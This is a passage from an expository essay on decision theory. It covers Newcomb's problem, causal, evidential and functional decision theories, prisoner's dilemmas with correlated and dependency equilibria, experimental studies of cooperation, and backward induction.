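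The expected value of one-boxing depends on whether the 99% is the share of forecasts that come true or the share of one-boxers who are predicted correctly. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that a predictor whose forecasts usually come true may still be wrong about most one-boxers. Suppose that 99% of her forecasts of each kind come true, but she forecasts one-boxing for only one player in a thousand. Then only about 9% of one-boxers find the million. One-boxing is worth about $90,000 on average instead of $990,000, which is still more than two-boxing is worth when the probabilities are conditioned on the player's choice.

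In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31% towards one-boxing. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

Most of them could accept the same causal graph. Something about you, call it your disposition, influenced both the forecast and your choice:

prediction ← disposition → choice

Arrows also run from the prediction and from the choice to the money you receive. This graph has the same structure as the one for the smoking lesion. The theories differ over which part of the graph to change when you suppose that you take one box.

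### Cutting the link at the act

CDT treats the choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from disposition to choice. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Neither act changes p, so one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

The usual objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer, with an average of $990,000 compared with $11,000 for two-boxers. Two-boxers reply that the two groups did not receive the same offer. Nearly all the one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and nearly all the two-boxers between nothing and $1,000. Among people who faced the same contents, those who took both boxes always did better. As *Why one-box?* points out, a two-boxer can agree that rationality is about winning and that winning means ending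 up with the most utility. But she thinks a one-boxer with a million dollars could have had $1,000 more.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, says he accepted this reply for decades and now finds it self-pitying. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. They imagine a different predictor, who pays only people who always pick the alphabetically first option. Her payments would not be an argument for choosing alphabetically, because she rewards a method of choosing. Newcomb's predictor, however, pays anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. A two-boxer can still answer that you can no longer change how predictable you were yesterday.

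Even a causal theorist should take one box if she sees a small chance that her choice influences the prediction. Schmidtz and Wright would one-box if they couldn't rule out such an influence. If the influence exists, one-boxing gains her $979,000, and if it doesn't, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better on CDT if she gives the influence a probability above about one in a thousand.

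In some versions of the problem, the choice certainly influences the prediction. If the "predictor" is a time traveller who watched you choose and then went back to fill the box, the causal graph has an arrow from choice to prediction, and CDT recommends taking one box. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, builds on Glymour and Meek's idea that choices are interventions, and uses causal graphs to analyse exotic decisions involving time travellers and crystal balls. On his approach, drawing the graph makes explicit what the agent assumes about causes and what question she is asking. The time traveller's record of success could match the ordinary predictor's exactly, so a causal theorist can't decide what to do from the statistics alone.

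In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz raises three problems for treating the choice as an intervention. One is that, in causal modelling, an intervention on the choice requires a cause of it that is independent of your disposition, and there may not be one. For example, your disposition might fully determine what you do, with the predictor erring only because she has an imperfect view of it. Your choice could not then vary independently of your disposition, but you would still face a decision, as a robot does even though its program determines its behaviour.

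An independent cause might also exist but be of the wrong kind. If random electromagnetic fluctuations in your muscles sometimes moved your hand, they would count as interventions in the technical sense. But you don't control them, so their consequences are no guide to what you should decide. The third problem, illustrated by Stern's example of the two meteorologists, is that an agent who is unsure of the chances can treat even an intervention as evidence about them.

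Schwarz would give up interventions and return to Lewis's formula, with one dependency hypothesis for a full box and one for an empty box. Each hypothesis already specifies the contents, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under either one, even if we condition on the ordinary choice. His version therefore still cuts the link between act and prediction, but it does so by giving the hypotheses the same weights for every act instead of removing an arrow from the causal graph.

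Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, uses interventions but denies that every choice is one. He argues that the details of Newcomb's problem can make it reasonable to think that you can't intervene, or to be unsure whether you can, and that neither CDT nor EDT gives the rational answer in every context. Given the stakes, if you use Jeffrey's formula and assume that the predictor can't foresee interventions, two-boxing comes out ahead only if you are at least about 99.9% sure that you are intervening.

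### Keeping the whole link

EDT conditions on your choice without changing the graph. Your choice is evidence about your disposition, which is evidence about the prediction, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000.

Not every evidential theorist accepts this result. Spohn reports that Eells thought his tickle defence also applied here, with awareness of your own beliefs, desires and intention replacing the felt desire, so that EDT recommends taking both boxes. The defence still has the exception Stern described, where the predictor also considers whether people follow through on their inclinations.

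A blackmail case makes a stronger objection to EDT, because self-knowledge doesn't help. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent that plays the stock market. There is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if one of two things is true:

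- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message; or
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The message explains all this but not which of the two is true. If the agent receives it and pays, there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million. If the agent receives it and refuses, there is a scandal and the agent loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether there was a scandal.

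Over many such cases, an agent that pays loses $100 million whenever there is no scandal and $150 million whenever there is one, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that refuses loses money only from the scandals, an average of $0.6 million. An evidential theorist could reply that, among agents who receive the message, those who pay always end up richer. But this reply restricts the comparison, just as two-boxers do when they compare only people who faced the same box contents. If the evidential theorist defends one-boxing by comparing everyone who plays, she should also compare all the agents here, and those who refuse are richer on average.

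EDT also has trouble with acts that the agent doesn't expect to perform. If you are certain that you will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero, and the usual ratio formula leaves its expected value undefined. Giving it a tiny probability may not help. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a cosmic ray had hit her, which makes it worth −$900, so she takes the $1, as she expected. An evidential theorist can say that no sensible person would start with that expectation, but EDT itself doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

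### Moving the cut to the disposition

A third option is to suppose a change in whatever produced both your choice and the prediction. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a node for each variable's *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of your choice is your *decision rule*, which specifies what you would do given what you observe. The predictor's method of forecasting depends on this rule, so the graph becomes

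prediction ← forecasting method ← decision rule → choice

with arrows from prediction and choice to the money, as before. CDT erases the arrow from the rule to the choice. If we intervene on the rule instead, both of its arrows survive. Setting it to "take one box" changes the choice and makes the box 99% likely to be full, so it is worth $990,000, and setting it to "take both" is worth $11,000. These are the evidential values, but we obtained them by intervening.

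The same method doesn't recommend giving up smoking, at least if the lesion works by influencing the decision rule. Changing the rule changes whether you smoke but not whether you have the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares use binding commitments to draw a similar contrast between the two problems. Before the predictor makes a forecast, a causal theorist would gladly commit to one-boxing, because the commitment would probably cause the predictor to fill the box. She would turn down a commitment not to smoke, since it wouldn't lower her risk of cancer.

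The obvious objection is that you are standing in front of the boxes now, and your disposition influenced the prediction yesterday. Some causal theorists say that it would have been rational to bind yourself in advance, but that if you didn't, you should take both boxes. Spohn tries to answer the objection without giving up CDT. He adds a node for your *decision*, meaning the whole state of beliefs and desires that leads to an intention, and separates it from the act of taking the boxes. If you decided early enough, your decision caused both the act and the prediction:

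prediction ← decision → act

It is then reasonable to decide to take one box. A simpler graph that omits the decision, which is the common cause of the act and the prediction, would need an arrow from the act to the prediction. That arrow would look like backwards causation, but Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" because it reflects the omitted common cause.

He finds the point easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan will check your intention, and you needn't drink the toxin to be paid. If you will decide only at noon, you will have no reason to drink it, so you can't intend to at midnight. If you can decide tonight in a way that rules out reconsidering, you should decide to drink it, and you will then get the money and be ill.

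The scientist asks for an early decision, but most people hear about Newcomb's boxes only after the predictor has finished. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, by being rational, and only discover this when you deliberate. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be similar. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. If you examine yourself and find no such commitment, his graph doesn't describe you, and he gives you no reason to leave the $1,000. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn and also recommends one-boxing, but it adds non-causal knowledge to the causal model instead of an early decision.

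The difference between a choice and a rule is clearer when the opaque box is made transparent. If you can see the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000, since you can no longer learn anything about the contents from your choice. Schmidtz and Wright would also switch to two boxes here. But the predictor foresees this, so people who reason this way usually find the box empty and average $11,000. People whose rule is to take one box if it is full, and both if it is empty, average $990,010.

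In this version, if the predictor forecasts whether you will one-box, you could one-box if and only if the box is empty, and she would always be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having her forecast what you would do *on seeing a full box*. Her forecast then depends on your rule, and the graph has no loop in which the prediction and the choice depend on each other.

### Changing the output of a computation

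Yudkowsky and Soares place the cut somewhere else again. On *functional decision theory* (FDT), you should think of your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes your beliefs and goals and returns an act. The predictor had a model of you, so she worked out, more or less accurately, what the same function returns. The graph is

prediction ← output of the function → choice

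An intervention that sets the output to "one box" makes the box 99% likely to be full, and setting the output to "both boxes" makes the box 99% likely to be empty. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

Unlike a disposition, which is a physical state of one person, the output of a function is a mathematical fact. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if neither has influenced the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same sum. Causal dependence is a special case of this relation, but mere correlation isn't. If two calculators both happen to be pink, buying a green one instead wouldn't have changed the colour of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the lesion as merely correlated with your decision, because it causes cancer without computing that decision. FDT therefore recommends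 one-boxing and smoking.

A fixed function can return only one output for a given input, so if yours returns "one box", there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes". Supposing that it did is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 were 3,159. On the standard account of counterfactuals, anything at all would be true if something impossible were, so the box would be both full and empty. To get a useful answer, we have to decide which other facts change with the output. The rules of arithmetic don't settle, for example, whether 6,288 + 1,049 would be 3,160 if the first sum were 3,159, because the supposition already breaks those rules.

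Yudkowsky and Soares consider asking instead what would happen if you used a different function, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor modelled the function you actually use, so the prediction would change only if that function returned something else. Their main reply is that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be impossible for it to be false. An FDT agent also needs only enough of this ability to work out how a prediction of her choice would change. For now, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is given a graph of these dependencies, much as CDT assumes that the agent is given a causal graph.

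The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true and so are reasoning about something that is possible as far as they can tell. An FDT agent may be nearly certain that she will one-box and that the box is full, but to evaluate two-boxing she still has to imagine that her function returns "both boxes" and that the box is therefore probably empty.

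The comparison with CDT is also incomplete because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, nobody can yet say what experiment would reveal the effect of changing a mathematical fact. By contrast, we could in principle learn a causal graph by assigning acts to people at random, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. We could also learn the effect of a decision rule by assigning rules at random.

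They also distinguish FDT's logical notion of dependence from its *updatelessness*, which means that it evaluates a rule without first conditioning on what the agent has seen. A theory can have either feature without the other.

| Theory | What it changes or conditions on | Opaque box | Transparent box, seen full |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on the choice and the observation | one | both |
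| CDT | intervenes on the choice, conditions on the observation | both | both |
| Updateless EDT | conditions on the rule | one | one |
| Updateless CDT | intervenes on the rule as a physical state | one | one |
| Updateful FDT | intervenes on the choice as a logical variable, conditions on the observation | one | both |
| FDT | intervenes on the rule as a logical variable | one | one |

FDT's strangest recommendation here is to leave the $1,000 behind even when you can see the million, and the table shows that this comes from updatelessness. Someone who finds it absurd could accept logical dependence and still condition on what she sees. Someone who wants to one-box in both versions can use updateless CDT, without supposing anything impossible. Logical dependence makes a difference when another agent runs the same program as you and your rule has no causal effect on that agent.

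### Why the lesion seems easier to cut off

People who imagine a non-smoker smoking usually leave her without the lesion. When they imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, many of them change the prediction too. Chris Leong asks why in *Counterfactuals*. He makes the cases as similar as he can, with a perfect predictor and a lesion that always causes both smoking and cancer. The lesion is outside the main part of the brain and affects it by sending hormones:

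lesion → brain → smoking

brain → choice of boxes

In both cases, something earlier causes a small gain and a large loss, and the act is perfect evidence of it. Leong considers whether the lesion is easier to disconnect from the act merely because it is a step further away, but he prefers to look at how tightly each pair of things is coupled. We can easily imagine that the hormones never arrive, which contradicts the story but is physically possible. It is hard to imagine a brain settling on one box while its owner deliberately takes two. We could add a chip that overrides the brain's output, but that would be a different problem.

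Leong still has to explain why the problem stays the same when the lesion's hormones never arrive. He argues that the objects in these stories have purposes. The brain is there to decide and the predictor to predict, so a story in which either fails seems broken. The lesion is there to cause both smoking and cancer. If it stops causing one, it still causes the other, and we accept the story as the same. Leong concludes that such counterfactuals depend partly on physical facts and partly on conventions about what counts as the same problem.

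We can test this by letting the predictor make mistakes. Suppose, as Schwarz did, that your brain fully determines your choice and that the predictor is wrong 1% of the time because she can't see all of your brain. We can then imagine your brain and your choice changing together while the prediction stays the same. This keeps the link between brain and choice intact, and it is physically possible because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. The tight coupling between brain and choice therefore can't explain why many people still imagine the prediction changing too. The explanation has to come from the link between brain and prediction, which is no tighter than the link between lesion and brain.

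The two parts of Leong's answer can also conflict, as when the lesion makes people take both boxes and the predictor scans for it, leaving the opaque box empty if she finds it. We can still suppose that the hormones never arrive, so the coupling is loose and we should be willing to cut it. But the predictor would then be wrong, which makes the story seem broken, so we should be unwilling to cut it. FDT recommends taking both boxes, in line with the loose coupling, because a scan for a lesion isn't a model of your reasoning.

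Spohn describes a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke is much more tightly linked to smoking. The desire causes cancer directly, and smoking itself is harmless. He concludes that you should neither have the desire nor smoke. This advice makes sense only if you can control the desire. If you already have it and can't get rid of it, abstaining won't protect you, however closely the desire is tied to the act. This suggests that tight coupling explains why some suppositions feel unnatural, but doesn't settle what an agent should hold fixed. Conventions about what counts as the same puzzle help even less, because they only determine whether a story has been retold correctly, and the agent wants to know what will happen to her.

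### Betting on your own choice

If you evaluate acts by counterfactual expectations that differ from your conditional ones, you may assign the same bet two different values. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Death perfectly predicts which of two cities you will choose to be in tomorrow, and will come for you there. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin that he can't predict. Choosing your city by tossing it would give you a one-half chance of surviving, which is worth $1,000,000 to you. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of your choice, so it already gives the better city at least a one-half chance of being safe. It therefore recommends saving the dollar, although you believe you will certainly die without the coin.

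Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of decision theory, uses bets to argue that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree for any act the agent might take. His argument covers every theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, not just CDT. Applied to Newcomb's problem, it could go like this. You think you are equally likely to take one box or both, so the probability that the opaque box is empty is 0.5.

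1. Before you choose, a bookmaker offers you a ticket that pays $100 if the box is empty. The sale counts only if you take both boxes. Given that you do, the box is 99% likely to be empty, so you gladly pay $98.
2. As you choose, he adds an offer to the option of taking both boxes, which is to buy the ticket back for $51. On the causal reading, taking both boxes leaves the probability of an empty box at 0.5. The ticket seems to be worth $50, and you sell it.

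If you take both boxes, you lose $47 whatever the box contains. If you take one, the sale is cancelled and you lose nothing. Adding a small side bet on which act you will choose would turn the two trades into a certain loss.

A causal theorist has at least two replies. She might foresee the second offer and refuse the first, but then she would be turning down a ticket she considers a bargain because she expects to misprice it later. Her better reply is that she will have decided by the time she picks up the boxes. CDT tells her to take both, and once she realises that she will, her probability that the box is empty rises to nearly 0.99 and she won't sell the ticket for $51. Her two expectations now agree for the act she performs, as Demski's argument requires.

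The causal and conditional readings may still give different probabilities for one-boxing. If she takes only the one box, the chance that it is full is about 1% on the causal reading and 99% on the conditional reading. A bet that counts only if she one-boxes can exploit this difference, provided there is some chance that she will. If she might one-box only because her hand could slip, the box would probably be empty after a slip too, since the predictor presumably modelled her reasoning and not her clumsiness. Her conditional probability of a full box is then also low, so it matches her causal judgement, which hasn't changed. The argument gives her a reason to make the two probabilities equal, but she can do that by lowering the conditional one and still take both boxes.

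Demski thinks the values an agent assigns to her acts should almost always match her conditional expectations, but shouldn't respond to the same kinds of reasoning. She needs values even for acts she knows she won't do, and those acts have no conditional expectation of the usual kind. In the cosmic-ray case, an agent who is sure she will take $1 could then still work out that taking $100 would make her richer.

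## Two players whose choices are linked

Newcomb's predictor has nothing to gain or lose from your choice. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a second player who faces the same problem takes the predictor's place. Ann and Bob must each cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. Ann's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
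| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that Ann and Bob are twins who reason so much alike that they usually make the same choice. Neither choice affects the other, so the causal graph is

Ann's choice ← shared way of reasoning → Bob's choice

Let m be the probability that their choices match, whichever act Ann chooses. On the conditional reading,

V(cooperate) = 3m

V(defect) = 1 × m + 4 × (1 − m) = 4 − 3m

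Cooperating has the higher value when m is above 2/3. If the twins match 90% of the time, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 to Ann and defecting 1.3.

On the counterfactual reading, Bob cooperates with some probability q, which stays the same whatever Ann does:

U(cooperate) = 3q

U(defect) = 4q + 1 × (1 − q) = 3q + 1

Defecting is better by 1, even if Ann is certain that Bob will choose as she does. If both twins reason this way, each gets 1 instead of 3.

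### Lewis's argument that this is a Newcomb problem

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He changes the payoffs to money. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves her own $1,000 behind. Neither prisoner can affect whether she gets the million. The only apparent difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on another person's choice instead of a prediction.

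Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction either. It is enough for the million to depend on some process whose result *could* serve as one. A good process would be to build a replica of you, put it in your situation and see whether it takes the $1,000. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as your fellow prisoner.

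Lewis shows that the conditional and counterfactual readings can disagree even when the other prisoner is a poor replica of you. They disagree if the probability that your choices match, averaged over your two possible acts, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. For these sums of money, the threshold is 0.5005, the same as the break-even accuracy of Newcomb's predictor. In the twins' game, defecting adds 1 to Ann's payoff and Bob's cooperation adds 3, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3.

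The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that the two problems make conflicting demands on what the players believe. If Ann is sure that Bob will match her, she no longer regards all four outcomes in the table as possible, so she doesn't seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013) defends Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas*. The objection is strongest for perfect twins. At a matching rate of 0.7, Ann still gives a substantial probability to a mismatch whatever she chooses, and the two readings already disagree.

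Lewis would take the $1,000 in both problems, however alike the prisoners are. He also thinks real prisoner's dilemmas are common, so people can't dismiss Newcomb's problem as too strange to matter.

Leslie (1991) draws the opposite conclusion from similar cases. He imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and admits that it isn't true causation, but he thinks it guarantees results just as well. A causal theorist can reply that "if I threw a stone, my double would too" is a backtracking counterfactual, and that a person choosing now can't change the earlier conditions it revises. The guarantee also requires a perfect double. If the twins match only 90% of the time, Ann's cooperation doesn't guarantee her twin's, and she has to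 rely on the conditional probabilities alone.

Ann's choice might also affect Bob's causally, if he can read her face. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) models players whose beliefs about what others would do can depend on the strategy they imagine switching to. Suppose that both twins intend to cooperate, but that if Ann changed her mind, Bob would notice with probability t and defect too. Defecting would then be worth 4 − 3t to her. If t is above 1/3, that is less than the 3 she would get by cooperating, and CDT recommends cooperating because Ann's change of mind would cause Bob's.

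### A private recommendation in the game of chicken

Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. When Ann considers another move, Bob's strategy stays the same, and she learns nothing about it from her own move. Spohn and Radzvilas write in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that theorists have taken the causal independence of the players' choices to imply that neither choice is evidence about the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

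*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) allows the players' choices to be correlated. A chance device picks a pair of moves, with probabilities both players know, and privately recommends to each player her move in that pair. The probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

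| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The device picks each pair except the crash with probability 1/3. If it tells Ann to go straight, she knows that it told Bob to swerve. She gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving, so she obeys. If it tells her to swerve, it is equally likely to have told Bob to swerve or to go straight:

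obey and swerve: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4

disobey and go straight: 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 0 = 3.5

She obeys again, and so does Bob by the same reasoning, so each averages 5. Without the device, the Nash equilibrium that treats them equally has each swerve with probability 2/3 and average 4.67.

The recommendation is evidence about Bob, and Ann keeps using that evidence when she considers disobeying. Being told to swerve leads her to give Bob a probability of 1/2 of swerving, and she uses the same probability to calculate that going straight is worth 3.5. As Aumann puts it, the payoffs change but the player's "information remains the same". If she conditioned on going straight instead, she would expect Bob to swerve for certain, since the device never tells both of them to go straight. Going straight would then appear to be worth 7, and she would disobey. That would be a mistake, because disobeying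 doesn't change what the recommendation told her about Bob.

Aumann argues that the same structure can arise without any device. He includes each player's action in the description of the state of the world, and proves that if the players start from the same probabilities and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given her information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. (Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

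In Aumann's model, a player's own choice is part of the information she uses to predict what others will do. This may seem odd, but Aumann replies that she is really conditioning on whatever information led her to the choice. Eells said much the same about the smoker who notices her desire to smoke before she decides. Aumann's reply assumes, as his model does, that a player's information determines her choice. If Ann and Bob share a habit of mind that neither is aware of, Ann could learn something about Bob from her choice that she hadn't learned from her information.

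The assumption that players share starting probabilities also matters a great deal. Aumann describes a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet both expect to win 3 on average, because each thinks the outcomes that favour her are twice as likely as the ones that don't.

No recommendation can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Ann learns from the device about Bob, defecting gives her 1 more than cooperating. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

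### Letting the evidence change with the act

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, set out to show that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational. In his *dependency equilibrium*, every act that a player might perform has the highest expected value available to that player, with each act's expected value calculated *conditional on that act*. When Ann considers another move, her probabilities for Bob's move change too, as they do in Jeffrey's formula.

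Suppose that the twins both cooperate with probability 1/3, both defect with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/6. Given either act by Ann, the probability that Bob does the same is 2/3, so both acts have an expected payoff of 2 for her. The same is true for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate would gain by defecting.

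The twins do better in a dependency equilibrium where they are certain to cooperate. Ann then never defects, so the probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects is undefined. Spohn therefore considers a series of distributions that give every outcome some probability and approach certain cooperation. In one of them, for example, both cooperate with probability 0.9898, both defect with probability 0.01, and each mixed outcome has probability 0.0001. Bob then defects 99% of the time when Ann does, so defecting is worth about 1.03 to her and cooperating about 3. Spohn proves more generally that any pair of moves that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

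Other series make defecting look better. If each twin intends to cooperate but defects by mistake one time in a hundred, independently of the other, then Bob almost always cooperates when Ann defects, and defecting is worth 3.97 to her. Spohn's definition requires only that *some* series favours cooperation. It shows what Ann would have to believe about her own defection for cooperating to be best, but gives her no reason to believe it. The treatment of acts with zero probability also affects which equilibria exist. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition, but *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that a slightly stricter definition would exclude some of them.

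Some dependency equilibria are very bad for the players. Suppose Ann and Bob want to go to a concert together, but Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. In one of Spohn's equilibria they always miss each other. Two-thirds of the time each goes to their own favourite, and one-third of the time each goes to the other's. Whichever concert Ann considers, her going there is evidence that Bob is at the other one, so both acts are worth nothing to her. This couldn't happen in a correlated equilibrium. If a device sent Ann to Bach, she would infer that Bob was at Stravinsky, keep that belief while she considered switching, and go there to meet him.

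The three concepts also give different results for chicken. Spohn calculates the highest payoff both players can get in a symmetric equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium can give them 5.25 each if the device tells both to swerve half the time and tells each player to go straight while the other swerves a quarter of the time, whereas in a dependency equilibrium both can simply swerve.

| Concept | Bob's move when Ann considers another move | Prisoner's dilemma | Highest equal payoff in chicken |
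|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | keeps the same probabilities | both defect | 4.67 |
| Correlated equilibrium | keeps the probabilities that Ann's recommendation supports | both defect | 5.25 |
| Dependency equilibrium | has new probabilities, conditional on the new move | both can cooperate | 6 |

Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, since each player's choice seems to depend on the other's. He answers, as he does for Newcomb's problem, that a common cause can produce the correlation without a causal loop. He calls such players entangled and says they are free either to keep the entanglement and cooperate or to break it and defect.

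It isn't clear what this freedom consists of. If Ann can break the entanglement by herself, she can get 4 by defecting while Bob still cooperates. If her breaking it would only be a *sign* that Bob was breaking it too, she has a reason to cooperate only if she already accepts the conditional reading.

With more than two players, some choices may be linked and others independent. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) represents the players as points in a graph, which specifies whose choices may depend on each other. Different graphs give a range of equilibrium concepts between Nash and dependency equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends Spohn's definition to games in which players have private information.

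### When people know the other player's move

Many people cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) tested whether this depends on knowing what the other player did. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) gives their results and those of a replication by Busemeyer and Matthews (2006).

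| What the player knew | Cooperated in 1992 | Cooperated in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| The other player defected | 3% | 9% |
| The other player cooperated | 16% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 34% |

In 25% of cases in the original experiment, a player defected against a known defector and against a known cooperator, but cooperated when she didn't know the other player's move. This seems to violate the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if you would choose an act on learning that something is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should choose it when you don't know which.

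A preference for fairness, which economists often use to explain cooperation, doesn't fit these figures well. A fair-minded player has most reason to cooperate when the other player has already cooperated with her, but players cooperated less than half as often in that case as when they didn't know the other player's move.

Someone who follows EDT could behave this way without making a mistake. While she doesn't know the other player's move, her own cooperation can be evidence that the other will cooperate. Once she knows the move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she defects. The same thing happens when the opaque box in Newcomb's problem becomes transparent. The sure-thing principle is reliable only if the act doesn't change the probability of the unknown event, and on the conditional reading it does.

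Shafir and Tversky have a different explanation, which they also apply to Newcomb's problem. They argue that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility. People see the advantage of defecting when they know the other player's move, but lose sight of it when they have two possible moves to consider. Shafir and Tversky also describe "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the other player's move although they know they can't.

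Later experiments asked players to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found that this reduced cooperation in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, from 77.5% to 55% in one and from 62.5% to 42.5% in the other. Perhaps a player who has just made a prediction treats the other's move as settled, and so stops treating her own move as evidence about it. Predicting may also lead her to think through a possibility she would otherwise have ignored. Croson found a similar effect in a game that isn't a dilemma, which is hard to explain by any special reason to cooperate.

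Busemeyer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Blanco and others (2014) in which predictions had the opposite effect. The player who moved first could defect and get 10, or cooperate and get 14 if the second player cooperated and 7 if not. When players first predicted how many second movers would cooperate, cooperation by first movers rose from 28% to 55%. The average prediction was 51%, which gave cooperating an expected payoff of about 10.6. In both this game and Croson's dilemmas, people who made a prediction were more likely to choose the act with the best expected payoff given that prediction. This supports Shafir and Tversky's claim that people often don't think through the other player's moves unless something prompts them to.

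Tesar (2020) reversed the order of the two questions. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, 65% of players cooperated when they chose before predicting, compared with 42% when they predicted first. Those who chose first were also more likely to predict that the other player would cooperate (52% compared with 39%). They may have taken their own choice as a sign of what others would do, or they may have been justifying that choice.

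Busemeyer and colleagues prefer models that use the mathematics of quantum theory. In ordinary probability theory, if Ann doesn't know Bob's move and just thinks sometimes that he will cooperate and sometimes that he will defect, the rate of cooperation has to lie between the two rates for known moves. The quantum models add an "interference" term to this average, which disappears once Ann knows or predicts Bob's move. To reach 37%, the term has to add at least 21 percentage points to the 1992 average. It can be positive or negative, so it can fit both the fall in Croson's experiments and the rise in Blanco's, but its presence alone doesn't predict which will happen.

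### Beliefs after a move that nobody expects

In games with several moves, players also have to consider what someone would do after an unexpected move. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, use a game in which Ann, then Bob, then Ann again chooses whether to stop or continue.

| Where the game stops | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's first move | 2 | 2 |
| Bob's move | 1 | 1 |
| Ann's second move | 0 | 0 |
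| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

*Backward induction* solves the game from the end. At her second move Ann would continue, because 3 is better than 0. Bob expects this, so he would continue and get 3 instead of 1. Ann expects Bob to continue, so she continues at her first move, and both get 3.

Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of the players' rationality leads to this outcome. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the theorem for games without relevant ties between payoffs. Stalnaker, whose formula for counterfactual expected value came up at the start, reached the opposite result with an example like this:

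- Ann plans to stop at her first move, but would continue at her second if she ever reached it.
- Bob plans to stop if he gets to move.
- Each knows the other's plan.

Given Bob's plan, Ann is right to stop, because stopping gets her 2 and continuing would get her only 1. It is harder to say whether Bob's plan is rational, because he never gets to move.

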